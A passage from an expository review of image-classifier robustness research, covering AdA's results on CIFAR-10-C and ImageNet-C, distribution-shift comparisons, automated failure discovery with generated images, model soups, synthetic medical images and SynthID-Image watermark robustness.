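Calian and colleagues proved that an idealised AdA is consistent, meaning that its expected error on random future corruptions approaches zero as the training set grows. The proof covers two-class problems and assumes that the search finds the true worst case and that some setting of the classifier's parameters labels every picture correctly. It also assumes corruption coverage, which requires that the corruptions available in training include every corruption that can occur in use and that none of them change a picture's true label. These two requirements are hard to meet together, because a wider range of corruptions is more likely to include some that make the object unrecognisable.

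A second version of the result allows for imperfect coverage. If 2% of pictures lie so close to the border between two classes that a corruption might change their label, and 5% of future corruptions fall outside the safe, covered range, the error is at most 7% in the limit of unlimited data.

An idealised DeepAugment is consistent under the same coverage assumption, so consistency is no reason to prefer AdA. Gowal and his co-authors argue for AdA on the grounds that DeepAugment minimises the average loss over its own distribution of corruptions, which may differ greatly from the real-world distribution. A worst-case search can still find corruptions that are rare in training, much as AdvMix found the rare green and blue digits.

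To check how well AdA could cover the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Gowal and his coauthors adjusted the weights of EDSR and CAE so that each network's output for a clean image matched the corrupted version as closely as possible. Across 640 corrupted images, the average SSIM was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE. Both networks approximated most of the corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. The check penalised large weight changes but didn't cap them at ν, so a close match doesn't prove that AdA would produce that corruption in training.

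AdA evidently helps with some corruptions that its networks can't imitate well. Training with EDSR cut the error on snow from 24.1% to 12.9% and on brightness from 10.1% to 7.0%. This is consistent with the proof, in which coverage is a sufficient condition.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C

All the classifiers in the table are ResNet-50s that Calian and colleagues trained in the same way. AdA uses EDSR. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of test photographs for the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

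| Training | mCE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 29.37% | 91.17% | 82.60% |
| AdA | 15.47% | 93.37% | 86.55% |
| AugMix | 12.26% | 96.09% | 89.90% |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 92.60% | 84.15% |
| AdA and AugMix | 9.40% | 96.15% | 90.35% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99% | 95.42% | 89.95% |
| All three | 7.83% | 94.92% | 87.35% |

AdA alone nearly halved the nominal error and raised accuracy on clean pictures, but it did worse on corruptions than either of the simpler methods. Combining all three gave an mCE of 7.83%, a record at the time, but this is only 0.16 points better than the paper's baseline without AdA, a margin too small to establish an advantage. Varying ν from half to one and a half times its default moved mCE between 7.83% and 8.41%, and none of the other four settings beat the baseline. The lead comes entirely from pixelated pictures,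 where AdA cut the error from 12.3% to 7.7%. On the other 14 corruptions, the baseline was slightly better on average.

The evidence that the search itself matters is stronger. With random changes to EDSR's weights inside the same small ball and no gradient steps, mCE was 28.35%, hardly better than with nominal training. Two gradient steps lowered it to 17.91% and four to 14.91%, slightly below the result with ten. DeepAugment works without a search, but its distortions are far larger than 1.5% of a layer. The choice of network also mattered. AdA had an mCE of 29.15% with CAE, probably because CAE blurs away too much detail in images only 32 pixels wide.

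Ordinary norm-bounded training also does well on this test. A network trained for the paper against ℓ2 perturbations reached 17.42% error, close to AdA alone. It did far better than nominal training on noise but worse on fog (33.9% error against 17.0%) and contrast (44.8% against 28.6%). Images with these two corruptions, like the brightened photograph, lie far outside the norm ball.

In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) improved on such adversarial training with a method related to PAT that needs less computation. They found that its gains added to those of AugMix and DeepAugment. Their best model had an mCE of 11.47%, with a smaller network than AdA's. Gowal and others had reached 12.32% in 2020 by training against ℓ2 perturbations with extra data. Both figures are better than AdA's when AdA is used without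 the other augmentations.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Calian and colleagues used all four corruption networks in AdA, each on a quarter of the images. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the original classes, and ImageNet-R contains renditions of the objects, such as stylised images.

| Training | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
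| Nominal | 82.40% | 74.88% | 62.97% | 18.04% |
| AdA | 75.03% | 73.20% | 61.30% | 24.43% |
| AugMix | 77.12% | 74.25% | 62.19% | 19.22% |
| DeepAugment | 73.04% | 72.25% | 60.50% | 21.67% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 70.05% | 71.57% | 60.11% | 22.32% |
| All three | 62.90% | 69.26% | 57.57% | 27.83% |

Here AdA improved on the best earlier combination by 7.15 points, a much more convincing margin than on CIFAR-10-C. About 70% of the reduction in raw error came from two corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression. On JPEG-compressed images, AugMix and DeepAugment together had raised the error from 55.9% to 72.0%, and adding AdA lowered it to 45.4%, so part of the gain came from undoing harm caused by the other two methods.

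The 62.90% did not beat the 53.6% that AugMix with DeepAugment had already reached in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. To save computation, Gowal and his colleagues trained on 128 by 128 pixel images, and their version of the same combination scored 70.05%. Their experiment therefore can't show whether AdA would add as much at full resolution.

### What AdA costs

AdA needs more computation than AugMix or DeepAugment. AugMix needs no extra network, and DeepAugment can prepare its images in advance with one pass each. AdA repeats its search every time the classifier trains on an image, and each search takes several forward and backward passes through two networks. It also needs a separate set of weight changes for every image, which took so much memory on ImageNet that each processor ran the search on one image at a time.

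The network with the best mCE was 5.62 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than the nominally trained network. AugMix and DeepAugment accounted for 3.31 points of this loss, and AdA for the rest. On ImageNet-V2, the best AdA variant reached 61.65% accuracy, which was still below nominal training. Calian and colleagues' claim that their method slightly improves generalisation to ImageNet-V2 is true only of some variants, and only in comparison with DeepAugment.

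On ImageNet-R, by contrast, every AdA variant beat nominal training. On CIFAR-10.1, AdA with U-Net and AugMix was the most accurate, at 90.60%, but its lead of 0.7 points over AugMix alone amounts to 14 of the 2,000 images. The combination with the record mCE reached only 87.35%. Gowal and his co-authors conclude that the best combination of methods depends on whether corruptions or natural shifts matter more. That may be too simple, since ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R both contain natural shifts and the results on them moved in opposite directions.

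### Robustness to small pixel changes

AdA never perturbs pixels directly, but it gives some protection against attacks that do. On CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ attacks limited to 2/255, accuracy was 0.47% with nominal training, 41.13% with AdA alone, 49.95% with the record combination, and 78.20% for a network that Calian and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The gap between the record combination and adversarial training is wider for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, with accuracies of 18.63% for the record combination and 67.06% for ℓ2 adversarial training. At ℓ∞ 4/255, half the usual limit, the record combination's accuracy fell to 13.88%.

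The paper's text and its ImageNet table disagree. According to the text, AugMix and DeepAugment by themselves leave less than 4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on both data sets. The table lists 13.18% and 18.16% for ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, while accuracy in the ℓ∞ columns stays below 4%. Either the column headings are swapped or the sentence in the text is wrong.

The sizes of the attacks suggest that the headings are right. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, changing every value by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, three times the ℓ2 limit, so the ℓ∞ attack should do more damage. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the same change has an ℓ2 size of only 0.22, so the ℓ2 attack is harsher. With the headings as printed, AdA with EDSR and DeepAugment kept 42.67% accuracy on ImageNet under the weaker ℓ2 attack, compared with 15.40% for nominal training. At ℓ∞ 2/255, AdA kept 1.16%. The comparison didn't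 include an adversarially trained network.

### Corruption benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The best scores on ImageNet-C now come from very large pretrained networks, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same shift from augmentation to pretraining. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6, where lower is better, for a network with seven billion parameters and a simple classifier on top. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1. These scores are weak evidence about AdA as a method, because the networks differ from AdA's ResNet-50 in size, training data and resolution.

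They may not be a good measure of robustness to new corruptions either. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that large web image datasets already contain blur, noise and compression, so a network trained on them has already trained on these kinds of corruption. They easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's in the web dataset LAION-400M. They replaced ImageNet-C's corruptions with six artificial distortions that should be rare even online, such as a mosaic of small unrelated images. Models' scores differed far more on this test than on ImageNet-C. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, so some large models do cope with unusual corruptions.

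Researchers who adapt models during use still test on ImageNet-C, often only at the highest severity, as in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, averaged only 25.7% accuracy on the benchmark, and 13.0% on Gaussian noise. Training on noisy pictures evidently isn't enough to make a model robust to them. The mCE formula is also used for models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies it to 49 corruptions, with another model in place of AlexNet.

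Recent work on smaller networks uses newer tests alongside the old ones. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses both CIFAR-10-C and a set of corruptions chosen to differ from those in it. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues select and vary the parts of a network's first stage that respond most stably to corruption. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Combined with AugMix, the method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised error on a set of ten newer corruptions from 74.8% to 75.4%.

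Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust to these edits, and that the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the models.

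## Later papers on measuring shifts and finding failures

The AdvMix and AdA papers each test a new method against a few others, mostly on the kind of shift it targets. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compares 19 existing methods on several kinds of shift, which required a definition of shift that fits very different image datasets.

### Three kinds of shift

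Wiles and colleagues describe each picture by its attributes, such as shape, colour and size. One attribute is the label, and the classifier should ignore the rest. If x is a picture and a is its full list of attributes, the probability of meeting the two together is:

$$p(a, x) = p(a)\,p(x \mid a)$$

The second factor, which describes what pictures with given attributes look like, is assumed never to change. A shift is then a change in p(a), the frequency of each combination of attributes. For example, red hearts look the same in training and in use, but they may be common in one and rare in the other.

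One of the datasets contains ellipses, hearts and squares in red, green or blue, and the classifier has to predict the shape. In the test set, every combination of shape and colour is equally common. Under spurious correlation, shape and colour go together in the training set. If nearly all the training ellipses are red, the hearts green and the squares blue, a network can do well in training using colour alone. Under low-data drift, one value of an attribute is much rarer in training than in testing, such as when the training set has only a handful of blue shapes. Under unseen data shift, the training set has no blue shapes at all. It must still include at least two colours, because a network trained only on red shapes can't learn that colour doesn't matter.

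Wiles and colleagues regard spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift as the building blocks of more complicated shifts. With two attributes, shape and colour, p(shape, colour) = p(shape | colour) × p(colour). Spurious correlation changes the first factor, and the other two shifts change the second.

In the experiments on spurious correlation, the training set always included at least one picture from a sample in which the two attributes were independent. Without one, the data would not show whether the label meant shape or colour.

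### Nineteen methods on six datasets

Four of the six datasets show simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys. The other two come from practical tasks. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, used to train classifiers to detect tumour cells, and iWildCam contains photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. For each dataset, the authors chose one attribute as the label and another to shift, such as the hospital or the camera's location. They trained more than 85,000 models, with five random seeds for each setting. The baseline was a ResNet with ordinary training, except that under-represented images were sampled more often.

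| Approach | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network design (5 methods) | Uses a different type or size of network | No consistent link between size and robustness |
| Hand-written augmentation (4) | Alters pictures with fixed operations, as AugMix does | Helps if the operations imitate the attribute that shifts |
| Learned augmentation (1) | Trains a network to change one attribute of a picture | Best under spurious correlation, smaller gains elsewhere |
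| Domain generalisation (5) | Tries to make the classifier's features independent of the shifting attribute | Rarely much better than hand-written augmentation |
| Adaptive methods (2) | Gives more weight to hard pictures, or adjusts the network to each group | No consistent gain |
| Pretraining (1) | Starts from a network trained on ImageNet | Often a large gain |
| Disentangling (1) | Classifies from the latents of a β-VAE, a generative model | Little gain, if any |

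Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier found no method significantly better than well-tuned ordinary training. Wiles and colleagues found some that were better, but none was best in every setting. Pretraining was the most consistent method under low-data drift and among the best under unseen data shift. However, its large gains came on the simple datasets, and it often did not help on the tissue and wildlife images, which are closer to the data a practitioner would have.

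Augmentation and DANN worked best on tissue images from unseen hospitals. DANN trains the features so that a second network can't use them to identify which hospital an image came from. On images from unseen camera locations, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and a plain four-layer network with three million worked best.

Hand-written augmentation gave equally uneven results. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets where object colour was the shifting attribute, but they lowered accuracy on the tissue images. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three. When the training set was small, hand-written augmentation generally did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

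The choice of label also affected the results. Every method scored almost perfectly when the task was to name the colour of ellipses, hearts and squares, and some shapes were left out of training. Naming the shape when a colour was left out was much harder, although the pictures were of the same kind. Networks evidently learn to ignore shape more easily than colour.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone. They recommend using whatever is known about the expected shift and trying simple augmentations that imitate it before anything more complex.

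### What the comparison implies for AdvMix

AdvMix was not among the 19 methods, so the evidence about it is indirect. The first half of its premise is that a classifier can learn to ignore an irrelevant property from pictures in which a generator has changed it. The success of learned augmentation supports this. In that experiment, a network takes a picture and a new attribute value, such as a red ellipse and the value "blue", and redraws the picture to match. The authors chose the new values at random and trained the classifier on the redrawn pictures. This method is close to RandMix and did best under spurious correlation, the problem that Color-MNIST poses.

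The comparison offers less support for the second part, that disentangled latents can supply these changes without anyone labelling the property. The redrawing network learned what to change from attribute labels, which AdvMix doesn't have. The β-VAE, which is designed to separate the attributes without labels, brought little or no improvement.

That result is only weak evidence against AdvMix, because the two methods use latents differently. The β-VAE classifier received only the latents, so it could not recover detail the encoder had lost, whereas AdvMix trains the classifier on whole images. Still, the comparison supports generated variation more strongly when the attribute that will shift is known and labelled.

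Researchers can also measure a shift without naming an attribute. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, generated both training and test pictures from latents, and defined the intensity of a shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

$$I = 1 - \frac{|S_{\text{train}} \cap S_{\text{test}}|}{|S_{\text{test}}|}$$

In one series, the training latents filled half of a sphere and the test latents filled a rotated copy of that half. A rotation of 45 degrees leaves a quarter of the test region outside the training region, so the intensity is 0.25. Accuracy fell as the intensity rose, even where the pictures looked almost the same to a person. Augmentation helped, but a drop of around 10% remained, and doubling the training set barely changed robustness.

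### Finding failures and describing them in words

In all these experiments, a researcher chooses the shift. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) aims to find failures that nobody had thought of. AdvMix could already search for misclassified faces, but it outputs a list of latent numbers, so a person has to guess from the pictures what went wrong. The newer method describes each failure in a sentence and tests whether the description is right.

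The search begins with a label, such as "fly". Imagen, a text-to-image model, generates many pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier labels the pictures, and the search keeps the mislabeled ones, ignoring confusions between closely related classes. The share of mistakes is the baseline failure rate.

Flamingo, a model that writes captions, then describes the misclassified pictures. One caption adds that the background is blurred, that the fly is in focus, that it is on a yellow flower and that the background is green. Each caption z is a hypothesis about why the classifier f fails on pictures with the true label y. To test it, Imagen generates new pictures from the caption, and the authors check whether the classifier fails on them more often than on pictures from the plain prompt:

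$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

The last step shortens the caption by testing each added sentence separately and then dropping adjectives from the most promising one, which here leaves "it is on a flower".

They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using three labels picked at random. For each label they picked one wrong answer by hand, so this part of the search was not fully automatic. Each cell in the table gives the rate for the plain prompt, then the rate with the added sentence.

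| True label | Added sentence | Any failure | Chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The flower made the network about nine times as likely to misclassify a fly and roughly 500 times as likely to label it a bee. This is another spurious correlation, since the presence of a flower doesn't determine whether an insect is a fly or a bee. Wiles and colleagues attribute the crayfish errors to a different weakness: the network can't identify the main subject of a photograph.

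The failure rates on generated images don't match those on real photographs. On ImageNet's test pictures of flies, the same network failed 8% of the time, about twice as often as on the generated flies on flowers. The paper suggests that Imagen's pictures are more typical, and therefore easier, than the photographs people take. The comparison between the two prompts is informative, but 4.11% is not an estimate of how often the network would fail in use.

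### Do the failures occur elsewhere?

To check whether the failures were specific to Imagen's pictures, the researchers repeated the test with other generators. With 30 pictures per prompt from DALL·E 2, the number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower, and the number of crayfish classified as chainlink fences rose from zero to four when it mentioned a net.

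They then collected 30 real photographs for each of four queries on Google Image Search. Errors towards "bee" rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower", and errors towards "chainlink fence" rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net". If flowers made no difference, two errors among the 60 fly photographs would both fall in the flower group about one time in four. The corresponding chance for the nets is about one in 18. The photographs show the same pattern as the generated pictures, but with so few errors they would be weak evidence on their own, especially for the fly.

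A larger experiment tested whether failures transfer between networks. It used captions of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and generated up to a thousand pictures per caption. This gave 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 and 9,536 of a vision transformer. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of the ResNet's set, and a second vision transformer failed on 77% of the transformer's. Networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet still failed on 39 to 53% of the ResNet's set and 50 to 61% of the transformer's.

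Some of this transfer may come from faulty pictures. Imagen drew the wrong object about 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts. In one example, the prompt was for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, but the picture showed a lemon and no visible saltshaker. Because the method keeps only pictures that a classifier gets "wrong", such errors are probably more common in the failure sets than among all generated pictures, and any other network would also fail on them.

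### What the search misses

Wiles and colleagues stress that their method can show that failures exist but can't prove that there are none. Inside a norm ball, such a proof is sometimes possible. For generated photographs, a probabilistic guarantee would require a generator that matched the true distribution of pictures, and Imagen doesn't. They report that about one crayfish in 10,000 turns blue, whereas 9% of Imagen's were blue. Imagen might also almost never generate some scenes that do occur, such as a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in a photograph in ImageNet's training set.

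The authors' Persian cat example shows what random generation can miss. The search found that a green background raised the failure rate to 0.64%. When the authors put the cat in snow instead, the rate was 8.15%, and confusion with snow leopards was five times as common as on the green background. The plain prompt seldom produces snow, so the search had few failures in snow to caption. A gradient search like AdvMix's might find such cases sooner, and the authors mention that the generator could be steered this way.

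Captions also limit the search. In one picture, a person can easily see why the network misclassified a crayfish as a chainlink fence, but the caption mentioned only the animal's colour, antennae and position, so new pictures made from it would not reproduce the failure.

### Averaging classifiers

If different shifts call for different classifiers, it would help to be able to switch between them cheaply. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, with Gowal as last author, did this by averaging networks' parameters. They trained a vision transformer against ℓ∞ perturbations and then retrained three copies of it, two of them briefly, against ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, and the third for 100 passes through the data, on unmodified pictures. Because all four networks started from the same parameters θ, they could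 be combined into a "soup":

$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\theta_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i = 1$$

The weights could range from −0.4 to 1.4, so a soup could also subtract one network's tendencies. For ImageNet and each of seven variants, the researchers tried 460 combinations on about a thousand labelled pictures and kept the best. Mean accuracy over the eight datasets was 64.24%, compared with 55.84% for nominal training. A single soup for all eight datasets reached 59.46%, slightly below the 60.14% of AdvProp, an existing method that trains on clean and adversarial pictures together.

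More than half of the gain over nominal training came from one dataset, in which each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. The soup scored 67.03% on this dataset, and nominal training scored 30.47%. The best soups for it gave the nominally trained network a weight of −0.4, which the authors think reduces reliance on texture. They chose the soup using all 1,280 pictures in the dataset, leaving none for a separate test. The average gain on the other seven datasets was 4.4 points.

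Model soups apply norm-bounded training to natural shifts, but choosing a good soup still requires labelled examples of the shift, though about 100 images were enough.

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) studies changes that imitate how people disguise forbidden pictures to get them past content filters. These changes are much larger than those used in norm-bounded training, and such training lowered accuracy on the disguised pictures. Larger networks and pretraining on more data generally raised accuracy.

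### Synthetic images for medical classifiers

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), again with Gowal as last author, applied learned augmentation to medicine. Like RandMix, their method involves no search. They trained a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, to produce images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, for a given hospital or sex. They then generated images in which each hospital or sex was equally common, while keeping the diseases at their original frequencies, and added these images to the real training data.

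On chest X-rays from a source not used in training, the synthetic images raised the average AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, by a relative 5.2% and narrowed the AUC gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The largest improvement was on photographs of skin conditions from Australia. When the training set had at most 100 pictures from the under-represented sex, the classifier's sensitivity to three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, was 63.5% better than the baseline's. However, the generator had trained on unlabelled pictures from the same source, so the shift was not entirely new to the system.

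For tissue images, combining synthetic images with random colour changes gave a reported 48.5% relative improvement over the baseline on an unseen hospital. The improvement over colour changes alone was 3.2%, so the colour changes account for nearly all of the gain. In the comparison of 19 methods, colour changes had lowered accuracy on the same tissue dataset, so even a simple augmentation can apparently help or hurt depending on the set-up.

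In the study's preprint, Ktena and colleagues (2023) also report that dermatologists found about half of the synthetic skin pictures good enough to diagnose. For those, the dermatologists' first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a separate set of real pictures. This is some evidence that the generated pictures keep their labels, which the AdvMix paper had to assume.

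The fairness results may not hold for other methods or hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that removing demographic shortcuts made classifiers fairer on data similar to their training data, but that the gains did not hold under distribution shift. That study did not test synthetic images.

### The changes that a watermark must survive

Gowal's later work on watermarks raises the same question of which changes a system should withstand. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a system that hides an invisible mark in AI-generated pictures. One network, f, adds the mark, and another, g, should answer +1 if a picture has it and −1 if not. Both must cope with everyday changes τ, such as compression or cropping:

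$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))), +1\big) + \ell\big(g(\tau(x)), -1\big)\Big]\quad \text{subject to}\quad d(x, f(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

The limit ε now keeps the mark from becoming visible, while the changes the mark has to survive may be large. These changes must leave the picture useful and its meaning intact. For everyday use, the formula averages robustness over these changes, whereas AdvMix and AdA use the worst case. The paper treats deliberate attacks as a separate problem.

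The authors listed by hand the changes that leave a picture's meaning intact, because no formula defines them. Their basic set has 30 transformations, including rotations, flips, photo filters and text overlays. They chose transformations that are accessible, meaning that anyone with a phone or a social media app can make them, and detectable, which seems to mean that people can see when a picture has been heavily altered. Human raters judged how strong each change could be before it spoiled the picture or altered its meaning.

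The AdvMix and AdA papers objected to training on a chosen list of changes because networks tend to fail on changes that aren't on it. Gowal and his co-authors now give a similar reason for making their list as complete as they can. They say that how networks generalise from one transformation to another is still poorly understood.
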